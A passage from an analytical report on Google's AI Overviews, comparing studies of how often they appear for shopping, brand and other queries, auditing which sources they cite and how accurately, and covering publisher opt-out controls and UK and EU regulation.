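Shopping contrasts with the panel even more than food does. In November 2025, Semrush found overviews for less than 3% of keywords in each of shopping, real estate, and arts and entertainment. Science had the highest rate of any industry, at 25.96%. The commercial panel had already reached 45.75% two months earlier. Semrush drew its industry figures from the keywords of about 11,000 websites rather than from a list of product comparisons, so the shopping group probably included many plain product and shop names.

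In September 2025, when the panel began, the share of ecommerce queries with AI Overviews rose from 14.4% on the 7th to 20.7% on the 30th, according to BrightEdge's *AI Overviews Just Grew 43.6% in Ecommerce Searches*. The panel's rate for that month was more than twice as high, although only part of the panel was ecommerce. Because the rate can change this much within a month, a monthly check in early September could have produced a noticeably lower starting rate than one at the end of the month, and so a larger rise over the year.

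The most likely reason for the gap is the modifiers. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed 5.47 million queries for 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026 in *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026). According to WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like*, comparison queries in that dataset triggered an overview 95.4% of the time and questions 85.9% of the time. Seer's May newsletter, *THE SIGNAL* (2026), describes these formats more vaguely as "where 85–95% of the AIO action is", but the figures are almost certainly coverage rates for each format rather than shares of all overviews, since they add up to far more than 100%. Comparison queries therefore had much higher coverage in Seer's data, which come mostly from 2025, than keywords in Semrush's general database, where the rate peaked at about 25% that year.

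Semrush's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of commercial keywords that bring up an overview. In the autumn of 2025, commercial keywords with an overview made up about 2.9% of its general database. If a fifth of the database was commercial, commercial coverage was about 15%, and if a tenth was, it was about 29%. To match the panel's 45.75%, commercial keywords would have had to be only 6% of the database. Growth of 71% by April would raise the first two estimates to 25% and 50%. The size of the commercial group is a guess, and the July study used a different list, but these estimates, like the other comparisons, suggest that until at least the spring of 2026, phrases like the panel's were much more likely to bring up an overview than other commercial keywords.

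### The jump in autumn 2026

The panel's last check was in August 2026. Since then, AI Overviews have spread quickly to shopping and brand-name searches, where they used to be uncommon.

The change was abrupt for Go Outdoors, a British outdoor retailer, according to Paine's figures. Until autumn 2025, less than 2% of the site's visibility in Google came from pages with an overview. That share then ranged from about 8% to 18% until the end of August 2026, when it began climbing to 87.4%. About five-sixths of the increase since April came in the ten weeks after 31 August. The same share for Currys, an electronics retailer, rose 67.5 points between 1 April and 9 November.

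Paine chose these retailers as examples, so they may have risen more than most shops. News sites also gained, by between 18.4 points (The Sun) and 70.7 points (The Observer). The 80% rate for all UK keywords doesn't show how common overviews are for shopping. If a fifth of the keywords were commercial, they could be the very ones without overviews, though the steep rises at two large retailers make that very unlikely.

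DemandSphere's rate for branded keywords jumped on 27 September and stayed above 80% afterwards. A repair to the company's software could have caused the jump, but other people soon found similar rates. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names*, reported on 30 September that Chris Long, who co-founded a marketing agency, had searched for about 100 large brands and got an overview for 93% of them. Schwartz also saw overviews for several names he tried, though not for Google's own name or for news publications. Ahrefs published a figure of 83% for branded searches on US desktop on 2 October, according to 日高 (2026), in *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ*, an article for Japanese businesses.

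The most careful check came later in the month from SE Ranking, another search-software company. It searched for 1,000 American brand keywords three times and got overviews for 827, 827 and 820 of them, an average of 82.5% (Deda, 2026, *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches*). Any single round would have given nearly the same total, which is mildly reassuring about trackers that check each keyword only once a month, though individual keywords may still have gained or lost overviews between rounds.

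Deda also found that more popular brands had overviews less often, the reverse of the pattern in Semrush's panel. Brands with over a million monthly searches had an overview 63.3% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those with fewer than 50,000. The share of actual brand searches with an overview is therefore probably below 82.5%. In Germany, the rate for brand names was only 40.4%, so the American result doesn't apply there.

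These counts include every overview, regardless of its position on the page. In most of Schwartz's examples, the overview appeared below the company's own link, and people had to scroll down to see it. The change is less drastic than the jump from 27% to 90.5% suggests, because someone who types "Samsung" to reach Samsung's website still finds the link first.

The rises for shops and for brand names may partly overlap. A retailer usually ranks first for its own name, so when Google adds overviews to brand searches, more of the retailer's visibility comes from results pages with an overview. Paine's totals don't separate brand searches, such as "go outdoors", from product searches, such as those for a two-person tent. But Go Outdoors had already risen above its old range, to 21.5%, by the end of August, four weeks before the jump in DemandSphere's data, so brand searches are unlikely to explain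 the whole rise.

None of these reports includes an explanation from Google. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the company began automatically opening some overviews in full in late August. That change pushes the ordinary links further down the page, but it can't increase the number of pages with an overview. Google's promise in May that people would reliably see an overview when they asked a natural-language question doesn't explain the finding either, since keywords such as "Adobe" aren't questions.

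A sudden jump across a whole class of keywords looks more like Google lifting a restriction than a gradual improvement in its models. If a better model had made Google confident about more answers, the share of brand names with an overview would probably have risen gradually. Google may have wanted more ways into AI Mode after combining it with AI Overviews, a change Pichai announced in July. That would give it a reason to put overviews on pages that didn't need a summary, but this is only a guess.

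Google could also reverse the change. Schwartz notes that Long reported overviews on brand searches about two years earlier, and describes them in his headline as having returned. In Semrush's database, overviews similarly became less common across all kinds of keywords between July and November 2025. The latest expansion had lasted at least into November in Britain, where the overall rate was at its highest yet.

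## Academic crawls of Google results

University researchers have also measured how often AI Overviews appear, and their rates are as far apart as the tracking companies'. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found an overview on 13.7% of the searches they ran. That summer, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported one on 97.0% of its searches. But academics describe where their queries came from and how they ran them, so readers can work out much of the reason for the gap.

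### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, a public service that lists searches that are rising in popularity. Every 24 hours from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program collected the trending US searches in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an AI Overview.

Just over half of these searches were about sport, where the rate was 9.8%, but excluding them raises the overall rate only to 17.8%. Many searches trended for several days and entered the data more than once. Weighting each distinct search equally gives a rate of 16.0%.

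The rate is probably low mainly because trending searches tend to be about news, and Google says it may not show overviews for breaking news. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found overviews on 8.1% of a separate set of trending searches they ran in December 2025. The rate was 4.8% for searches that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones, as you'd expect if Google waits for a story to settle.

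Some news did bring up a lot of overviews. Xu and colleagues recorded a rate of 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission around the Moon, and 22.3% on 16 March, when people were looking up the Oscars. Perhaps more of those searches had answers that websites had already published, such as a launch time or a list of winners.

The rate also varied by subject, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. For shopping it was 14.6% (23 overviews on 158 searches), far below Semrush's 88%. The sample is small, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 21%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The searches also differed from Semrush's. One was "costco finds", which names a shop without requesting a comparison or judgment.

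Subject labels can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of trending political searches and suggest that Google is restricting them on sensitive topics. But when Grossman and colleagues asked Google what individual American politicians were known for, 93.8% of the questions produced an overview, so Google clearly had no general block on politics in December 2025. The 7.5% may mostly reflect how people search for political news, since across all subjects only 9.5% of trending searches that weren't questions produced an overview.

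The crawl also suggests that a single check, like each of Semrush's monthly ones, is a decent guide to what Google shows for a phrase around that date, at least for trending searches. When the same search trended again on a later day, Xu and colleagues got the same outcome, overview or no overview, 95.9% of the time. At an overview rate of 13.7%, independent outcomes would have matched only about 76% of the time.

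### Questions and longer phrases

Xu and colleagues counted a search as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how", "who" or "is". Google showed an overview for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. Searches starting with "how" had the highest rate among the common types, at 84.3%, while those starting with "did" had a rate of only 39.8%. A "did" question often has a one-word answer, and in a set of trending searches it may well be about a recent event, such as a sports match.

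The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many questions the list contains. If $q$ is the share of questions, then

$$\text{overall rate} = q \times 64.7\% + (1-q) \times 9.5\%.$$

Questions made up 7.6% of the searches, so they contributed 4.9 percentage points to the overall rate of 13.7%, and the other searches contributed 8.8. If half of the searches had been questions, the overall rate would have been about 37%, almost three times as high, without any change in Google's behaviour.

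This calculation assumes that the extra questions would have resembled the ones already on the list. Even a list made up entirely of such questions would have had a rate of 64.7%, so adding more of them can't raise the rate to 88%.

Longer searches had overviews more often as well, with one exception.

| Words in the search | All searches | Excluding questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
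| 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 33.9% | 18.5% |
| 6 or more | 58.1% | 38.7% |

The dip at two words is probably due to names, since trending two-word searches are often people or fixtures. For longer searches, much of the rise in the middle column comes from questions, which tend to be long. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports more overviews for longer searches, questions and full sentences, based on real people's searches from March 2025.

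Length explains little of Semrush's 88%, even though a phrase like "best smartwatch for women" is longer than most trending names. In the crawl, only 17.0% of four-word searches that, like this one, didn't start with a question word had an overview. For three-word phrases like "keurig vs nespresso" the figure was 12.6%. These phrases resemble questions in meaning. Someone who types "best smartwatch for women" wants to know which smartwatch is best for women, but software that looks only at the first word won't count the search as a question.

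### Two audits with much higher rates

Li and colleagues drew 500 queries at random from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches that researchers use to train and test question-answering software. They ran the queries on Google from Milan between 20 June and 10 July 2026 and got usable records for 499, of which 484 (97.0%) had an overview. Excluding three pages that Google had blocked, the rate was 97.6%. Overviews appeared about as often for Chinese translations of the same queries. On Baidu, the Chinese search engine, the rate for AI summaries was 82.0% in Chinese and 4.0% in English.

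Most of the queries seem to have been requests for facts. Of the 18 examples Li and colleagues print, 13 start with one of the question words that Xu and colleagues used. Even the shopping examples include "cost to replace brakes" and a question about whether to buy a car from a dealer. Every subject, including shopping, had a rate above 90%, although five of the six had only 10 to 51 queries each.

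The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, though. If 13 in 18 of the queries were questions and Google had treated them like the trending searches, the overall rate would have been about 49%, which is 48 points lower than it was. The most obvious explanation for the gap is that "what are electromagnetic waves made of" has had the same answer for a long time, with plenty of pages to draw on, while a trending question may be about something that happened an hour ago.

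Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used an even narrower set of queries. They started with ORCAS, a public collection of 10.4 million distinct Bing searches, and kept those about pregnancy and baby care. From these, they sampled only searches phrased as proper questions and added reworded versions of some. In April 2025, 1,272 of the resulting 1,508 questions (84%) had a visible overview.

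That was a year before the trending crawl and only a month after Semrush found overviews on 13.14% of the keywords in its general database. Google was already showing overviews for most questions about babies while leaving them off most other searches. Grossman and colleagues also used ORCAS, but took 5,000 searches meant to represent what people ordinarily type. They found a rate of 51.5% in December 2025, well below 84% even though overviews had been spreading for eight more months. The narrower focus on babies must have affected the rate more than the difference in dates did.

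### The same products, worded differently

Grossman and colleagues also ran the experiment most relevant to Semrush's figure. They took 500 real product searches from Amazon and had Gemini rewrite each one as a comparison and as a question. They then ran all 1,500 searches on Google within the same two days in December 2025, using the same software and settings.

| Type of search | Example | Share with an overview |
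|---|---|---|
| Original | "star lamp projector galaxy" | 17.4% |
| Comparison | "Compare star lamp projector galaxy vs aurora projector" | 88.2% |
| Question | "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?" | 92% |

A list of products can produce a rate near that of the trending crawl's shopping searches or near Semrush's, depending on what the searcher wants to know. The match between 88.2% and 88% is partly luck, since the phrases and dates differ, but it is still good independent evidence that a rate as high as Semrush's is realistic for product comparisons.

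The 71-point difference can't be attributed to wording alone, because the new versions also change the request. Someone who types the name of a lamp may just want to buy it, while someone comparing two lamps is still deciding. A second test in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Grossman and colleagues reduced 1,000 factual questions to keywords, turning "when was the first cell phone call made" into "first cell phone call". The rate fell by only 9.7 points, from 86.2% to 76.5%.

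Turning a keyword into a question seems to add about ten points, far less than the 55-point gap between questions and other trending searches in the crawl. Most of that gap probably arises because people use questions to ask for explanations and bare names to follow the news or reach a website.

Small changes in wording can still affect whether an overview appears. Hu and colleagues wrote positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Google showed overviews for 76.4% of the positive versions and 86.6% of the negative ones. The Semrush panel has only one phrasing for each keyword, so some of its 48 keywords without an overview might have had one with slightly different wording.

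### Date, country and browser

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 queries twice, about ten months apart. About two-thirds of the queries were questions. In the United States, the share with an overview rose from 42% in autumn 2024 to 67% in the second run. Because the queries were the same, the increase must have come from changes Google made between the two dates.

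The increase varied by type of query. Across the seven countries that had overviews in both years, the rate for questions rose by half, to 74%. The rate for statements nearly tripled, to 45%, and the rate for searches aimed at a particular website rose from about 3% to 15%. Shopping queries rose from 5% to about 16%, still close to the low rates for product searches in the other two studies. The worldwide rate for Covid queries jumped from 1% to 66%, which suggests that Google lifted a restriction on the whole subject.

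Aral and colleagues also ran the queries from 243 countries and territories and found that location was a better predictor of whether an overview appeared than wording or subject. This is largely because Google hadn't launched overviews everywhere. France and Turkey had none, and Iceland had them on 7.4% of searches, but in most countries with overviews the rate was between 55% and 70%. Location within the United States seems to matter much less. Hu and colleagues repeated their searches from five places and found no significant difference.

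Semrush and the trending crawl both used American results, so the country can't explain why Semrush's rate is so much higher. The Milan location is also unlikely to explain the 97.0% rate. Peec found overviews less often inside the European Union than outside it, so an American location might have given an even higher rate.

Li and colleagues were logged in to a Google account, while the trending crawl and the baby care audit used browsers that weren't. Nobody has tested how much being logged in affects the number of overviews. Grossman and colleagues came closest when they ran 100 searches both from a signed-in laptop and through automated software. The sources cited in the overviews overlapped about as much between the laptop and the software as between two automated runs, but the test didn't compare how often overviews appeared.

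The type of device made little difference. Grossman and colleagues imitated a phone for their main results and found overviews on 65.6% of all their queries. On a desktop, the rate was 67.2% for smaller samples of the same queries. This suggests Semrush's desktop result would have been similar on phones, if the pattern also holds for commercial phrases.

The detection method can matter more. In the baby care audit, Google's page code contained another 157 overviews that were hidden from users. Software that searched only the code would have counted them and reported 95% instead of 84%. In the trending crawl, hidden text was too rare to affect Xu and colleagues' rate.

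Their program could also have missed some overviews, but it found them on 84.3% of "how" searches, so it must have detected at least 84.3% of the overviews on those pages. If it did equally well on other pages, the true overall rate was at most about 16% (13.7% divided by 0.843).

### How much of the gap each difference could explain

Semrush's August rate is 74 percentage points above the overall rate in the trending crawl. The kind of search could account for nearly all of that gap, because switching from product names to comparisons added 71 points in the December experiment. Missed overviews could account for two or three points. The device and country probably explain almost nothing. Login state is also unlikely to matter, since tracking software normally doesn't sign in to a personal account, though Semrush hasn't said how it collected these pages.

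The effect of the date is harder to judge. Semrush's last check was in August 2026, four months after the trending crawl ended. If the panel's rate rose steadily from September 2025, it was about 73% in April, and the later date explains about 15 points of the gap. If the panel had already reached 88% by April, the date explains none of it. It seems unlikely that the rate stayed at 45.75% until April and then rose by 42 points, because Semrush's larger study found overviews spreading quickly across commercial keywords between November and April.

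The December experiment doesn't show when the rise in Semrush's panel happened. AI Overviews already appeared on 88.2% of the experiment's comparison queries, while the rate for brand comparisons in the panel rose from 63.41% in September 2025 to 86.59% the following August. Most of that rise may have happened before Christmas. Or Google may show AI Overviews more often for a full instruction beginning with "Compare" than for a search like "keurig vs nespresso", in which case the panel's rate could have risen later.

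The separate estimates can't be added together. The 71 points for the kind of search and the 15 for the date already total more than the whole gap, and the repeated searches by Aral and colleagues show that the effect of the date depends on the kind of search. No study has separated all these influences. Grossman and colleagues varied the wording at one date, while Aral and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the date. Grossman and colleagues have published their queries, so another team could rerun the same 1,500 product searches and measure how much the AI Overview rate for each wording has changed since December 2025.

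## Audits of what the answers cite and claim

A shopper who searches for "keurig vs nespresso" will now usually see Google's summary of other people's pages before the pages themselves. Brands and reviewers have reason to care which pages Google uses and whether the summary matches them. There is much less evidence on these questions than on how often overviews appear, and most of it comes from searches unlike Semrush's 400 keywords.

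### Brands' own pages and everyone else's

For the brand comparisons in its panel, Semrush found that Google cited Zapier, YouTube and review sites. Zapier sells software that connects other programs and publishes guides to business software, so it is a natural source for a search like "hubspot vs salesforce". Rijo adds that overviews often quote such sites rather than the brand's own page.

"Often" doesn't give a rate, and the nearest figures come from searches for brand names alone. Deda found that 61% of the citations on those searches came from platforms that brands can manage or take part in. That category is much wider than a brand's own website, since a company can join a forum without controlling what people write there. Of the brand pages Google cited, 62% weren't in the top ten ordinary results.

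Google's AI products seem to be citing social media more often. Semrush's *AI citations to social media & UGC grew 52%* reports a 52% increase for those products as a group and a 44% fall for ChatGPT. (UGC is user-generated content, such as forum posts and amateur videos.) These percentages don't show what share of citations such sources had to begin with, though.

*Google AI Overviews Decoded* is a student project by Muhammad Iqbal at Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center. (He isn't the Iqbal who worked with Xu.) He ran 160 queries, split equally among four industries and four kinds of intent. Google showed an overview for 69 of them, with 1,024 sources in all, or about 15 per overview.

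Iqbal sorted the sources into four categories that marketers use: paid (advertising), owned (pages the brand controls), earned (other people's coverage of the brand) and shared (places like Reddit, YouTube and Quora). He put affiliates, sites that collect a commission when a reader buys through their links, in a separate category.

Owned pages made up 47% of the sources and shared pages 11%, leaving 42% for earned, paid and everything else. Affiliates and publishers accounted for 84% of the earned sources, so they made up at most about 35% of the total. On these figures, brands do rather better than Rijo's description of the Semrush panel suggests.

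But only 16 of the overviews came from commercial queries, compared with 39 from informational queries and 14 from navigational ones. Google showed an overview for 40% of the commercial queries. If the commercial overviews had the average number of sources, they supplied about 237 of the 1,024. Brands' own pages could therefore have made up 47% of all sources whether they were none of the commercial sources or all of them.

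When Iqbal reweighted the results to match how people really search, the mix of sources changed by at most 3 percentage points, so informational and other queries probably don't differ greatly in the sources cited. But the other queries include navigational ones, where the brand's own site is the obvious source, and these may hide a lower share of citations to brands' own sites for commercial queries.

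### An audit of product recommendations

The most detailed work on shopping advice is *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers picked out 2,528 requests for buying advice from two public collections of messages that people had typed to chatbots. They selected 117 of these about physical products, leaving out any that were very specific or mentioned a place, and kept the original wording and spelling.

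They ran each request through Google three times, about two and a half hours apart, using home internet connections in the Netherlands. They also gave the same requests to the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots. Their software recovered AI Overview content from 134 of the 351 Google searches (38.2%).

The 38.2% is far below Semrush's 88%, and the reason isn't clear. Requests to a chatbot tend to be phrased as questions, which usually bring up more overviews, so the phrasing doesn't seem to explain the gap. A location in the European Union can't fully explain it either, because Li and colleagues got overviews on 97.0% of their mostly factual queries from Milan. The software may have missed some overviews, so 38.2% is best read as a minimum. If it missed a particular layout, the findings below may not hold for overviews with that layout.

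One request was for the phone with the best camera. The overview described the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as widely rated the best, while ChatGPT's answer was the iPhone 17 Pro Max, which it called "my pick". The difference in tone turned out to be typical. These are the shares of answers with each feature, among answers that named a product or brand:

| Feature of the answer | AI Overviews | Gemini | ChatGPT |
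|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a product "best" | 48% | 43% | 73% |
| States a preference in the first person | 2% | 7% | 79% |
| Groups products by category | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Includes a question for the user | 97% | 94% | 82% |

Overviews hardly ever present a choice as the AI's own, but about half still name a winner. The very high rate of questions may be related to AI Mode, since a closing question gives people a reason to continue there.

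### How much the answers change

To see how stable the recommendations were, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the products named in each pair of repeats. They used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two lists of five products have three in common, they name seven different products in total, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.421 for AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the comparison treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

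Overviews were therefore the most consistent of the three, but a shopper who repeated a search later the same day could still expect a couple of new names in a list of five. Whether an answer called something the best also varied. Depending on the system, the three repeats didn't all match on this point for 27% to 40% of requests.

The sources changed about as much as the products. Of the 134 overviews, 120 displayed at least one source, and the typical one cited five websites. The websites cited in two runs of the same request overlapped by 45.9% on average. Three runs together cited an average of 7.5 different websites.

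This matters for anyone reading a vendor's list of cited sites. A single monthly check seems a reasonable way to find out whether an overview appears, but it captures only some of the sources shoppers see, because a reviewer missing in the morning may well be cited by the afternoon.

The count of sources also depends on which links are included. Google puts some links in the text of an overview and a longer list in a panel beside it. In this audit, the panel had an average of 5.8 websites and the text had 4.9. Every site in the text was also in the panel, so a tracker that reads only the text will miss some sources.

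The most common sites were Reddit, which appeared in 35.0% of the overviews that displayed sources, and YouTube, which appeared in 30.0%. In all, 265 different sites appeared, and the 55 most common accounted for half of the appearances.

| Type of website | Share of websites displayed |
|---|---|
| Editorial and product reviews | 25.4% |
| Forums, social media and other user-generated content | 22.2% |
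| Retailers and marketplaces | 17.8% |
| Manufacturers and brands | 16.1% |
| Other types | 18.5% |

About a third of the sites belonged to companies that make or sell products. Of the overviews, 61.7% drew on three or more types of site, so a reviewer's test result and a shop's sales copy could appear in the same paragraph. An AI model sorted the sites and the researchers only spot-checked the results. They treat these shares as exploratory.

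The 16.1% for manufacturers and brands is much lower than the 47% in the Medill study. The two figures are compatible, because a request for a good cheap headset doesn't name a company whose site Google might cite. The gap does suggest that the 47% is a poor guide to open-ended shopping questions. Neither figure shows what to expect for "keurig vs nespresso", which names two brands but also calls for an outside opinion.

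### Cited pages and the first page of results

Google describes overviews as backed by top web results. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing the websites cited in the 7,583 overviews from their crawl of trending searches with the ordinary links on the same results pages. Of the cited websites, 29.8% weren't among those links, and only 31.5% were among the first five.

This is roughly what you'd expect from query fan-out, and it gives small review sites a chance to appear for phrases where they couldn't rank on the first page.

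Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Cited pages from sites outside the first page of search results scored no worse than those from sites on it, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.724.

It is harder to say whether overviews have better sources than the ordinary results. Pages cited in overviews had an average rating of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page links, but the first page includes many social media links far down. The top link alone averaged 0.777, slightly above the 0.740 for overviews on the same searches. The ratings were also made for news, so they are of little use for judging product reviews.

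For shopping searches, 25.9% of the overviews' citations (60 of 232) went to social and video platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14.2% for all subjects and 54.4% of the ordinary links on the same pages. The shopping sample included only 23 overviews, but overviews probably do cite these platforms less than the first page does, because the same was true in all 19 categories.

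### Checking claims against the cited pages

To check whether the overviews represented their sources accurately, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, break each overview into single factual claims. They downloaded the text of the cited pages, and the model compared each claim with all of the pages cited in that overview and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
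|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The study's headline figure of 11.0% for unsupported claims combines the Ambiguous, Incorrect and Omitted categories. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another named a Coachella ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned.

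A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and the ticket seller may well have been right. A supported claim can also be false, if the cited page is mistaken. For example, if an affiliate site praises a bad vacuum cleaner and Google repeats the praise accurately, the claim counts as Clear.

The errors were unevenly spread. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews, while fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%. Someone who reads a few overviews a day will mostly see sound ones and occasionally a very bad one, and nothing in the text will help them tell which is which.

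Two people also checked a sample of the model's labels by hand. They agreed with 98 of 100, and the other two labels were too generous. But they checked only 20 claims in each category, and Clear is such a large category that even a small error rate there would matter. If 3% of the Clear claims lacked support, the 11.0% would rise to about 13.5%.

### Why the true rate could be lower

The main problem with the 11.0% figure is that the researchers didn't download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which are hard to collect automatically. If Google took a fact from a YouTube video, the model couldn't find it and would probably have labelled the claim Omitted.

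Xu and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. Of the 9,449 claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 5,658 were in overviews that cited at least one social or video page. Suppose that every one of those claims was in fact supported by a page the researchers hadn't read. Taking them away from the 10,816 unsupported claims gives

$$\frac{10{,}816-5{,}658}{98{,}020}\approx 5.3\%.$$

This is a very generous assumption. A typical overview cites eight pages, and one video among them is unlikely to explain every missing fact.

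It also goes too far by the study's own rules. If a cited page contradicts a claim but a video supports it, the label should change from Incorrect to Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. Only the Omitted claims could turn out to be supported. About 61.8% of those were in overviews with a social or video source, and removing them lowers the unsupported rate to about 6.7%. Allowing for this problem alone, the true rate is between 6.7% and 11.0%.

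Timing causes a different kind of false alarm, because the program often collected the cited pages hours or days after Google wrote the overview. The temperature on a weather forecast page would have changed, so the model would mark a correct claim as wrong. That is why only 48.2% of claims about climate, a category full of weather searches, appeared to have support.

Some shopping searches had the same problem because they were about products trending at that moment, whose prices and stock presumably changed before the program visited the pages. Without these real-time searches, the supported share for shopping rose to 85.9%. With them, it was somewhere between that and 76.9%, the lowest rate for any subject apart from climate.

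Even after the correction, shopping was at the bottom of the range for the other 18 subjects, which reached 94.8% for health. Google's stricter standards for health may explain some of the difference. The unread videos may also contribute, because shopping overviews cited social and video platforms nearly twice as often as overviews in general.

The 23 overviews would contain only about 300 claims, and claims from the same overview tend to be right or wrong together, so the 85.9% is a rough indication that shopping overviews have more unsupported claims than most. It doesn't measure the accuracy of overviews on Semrush's panel, which mostly covers searches for comparisons and reviews rather than trending product names.

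### A review site's choices

A review site spends money testing products and earns it back when people visit, usually through advertising or commissions. An overview can give readers the site's verdict without their visiting the site. It can also credit the site with something it never wrote, as the Incorrect claims show.

For a long time, such a site had no good way to opt out of AI Overviews. Adding a "nosnippet" instruction to its pages kept their text out of overviews but also removed the extract under its ordinary link. A "noindex" instruction removed the page from Google altogether. Google-Extended, a separate control, applies to Google's AI products outside Search, so it doesn't affect overviews.

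In June 2026, Google began testing a switch in Search Console that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no traffic from those features, and Google doesn't use the choice to rank it elsewhere. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reported that the test would start with a small group of British site owners before a worldwide release. Owners in other countries, including the United States, have since seen the switch, according to Herdl's *Search Generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*.

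Leaving the overview is risky for a single site because Google can still write it from other sources. Google swapped sources freely between runs in the product audit, which suggests that replacements are easy to find. A site that left would keep any ordinary link it had, but the link would sit below a summary of its competitors' reviews. A site that doesn't rank on the first page would lose its only appearance there.

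If every serious reviewer of coffee machines opted out together, Google would find it much harder to write a good overview. But each of them would then be tempted to opt back in and get all the citations. A very large publisher may have some bargaining power on its own, but a small review site almost certainly doesn't.

A site deciding whether to leave Google's AI features also needs to know what its citations are worth. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes new figures on how often a site's pages appeared in these features, broken down by page, country, device and date. Because the figures count appearances rather than visits, a site can't tell from them alone what it would lose by leaving.

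### What Britain requires

Google offered the switch while under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of its generative AI. Anyone who puts content on the web counts as a publisher, including someone who runs a review blog alone. Publishers can refuse training and fine-tuning, in which Google uses their content to build or adjust a model, and grounding, in which a finished model uses a page to write an answer. Google may not rank a site lower in the ordinary results for refusing.

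Publishers must be able to choose, by site section or by page, whether Google uses their content for grounding in Search. A review site could then offer Google its news and withhold its test results. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it would need the full nine-month implementation period for page-level controls, so they may not arrive until March 2027. Google also said it wasn't feasible to remove content that its models had already learned from, so opting out now protects future reviews better than old ones.

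Google must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit that content clearly and accurately. The second duty is directly relevant to the Incorrect claims, although Google could take "reasonable steps" and still make many errors.

Several publishers had asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode because they felt they needed to appear at the top of the results page. The CMA decided it hadn't yet seen a convincing case for finer controls. It also didn't set a price for content. It expects that publishers' right to refuse will help them negotiate deals with Google, and it has left open further measures if that doesn't happen.

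*CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026) reports another British rule, which requires Google to rank ordinary results objectively. The rule might help a review site that suspects Google of favouring others.

### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission has moved more slowly on AI Overviews. In 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google's use of web content for AI breaks competition law. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in the summer of 2026 about whether the opt-out is good enough, with answers due by 28 August.

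In July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google ranks its own services, including comparison shopping, more favourably than those of rivals, and fined it 460 million euros. The finding didn't cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. The ruling may benefit a price-comparison site, but it gives a reviewer no new say over Google's summaries.

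Google launched AI Overviews in France the day before that decision. By the end of October, five French publishers' groups had complained to the Commission and submitted evidence from the launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The investigation was still open then and could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. In the meantime, review sites in the European Union depend on whatever controls Google offers.

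## Evidence on what searchers click

How many visitors a website loses to AI Overviews depends on what people would have clicked without them. The best evidence so far comes from an experiment that randomly assigned who saw overviews. Comparing results pages with and without overviews can't settle the question, because Google shows overviews for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who asks when the next full moon is, for example, may not want a link even without an overview.

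### An experiment with 1,065 people

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension that could remove an overview from the results page as it loaded. The links below moved up to fill the space, so nothing looked missing.

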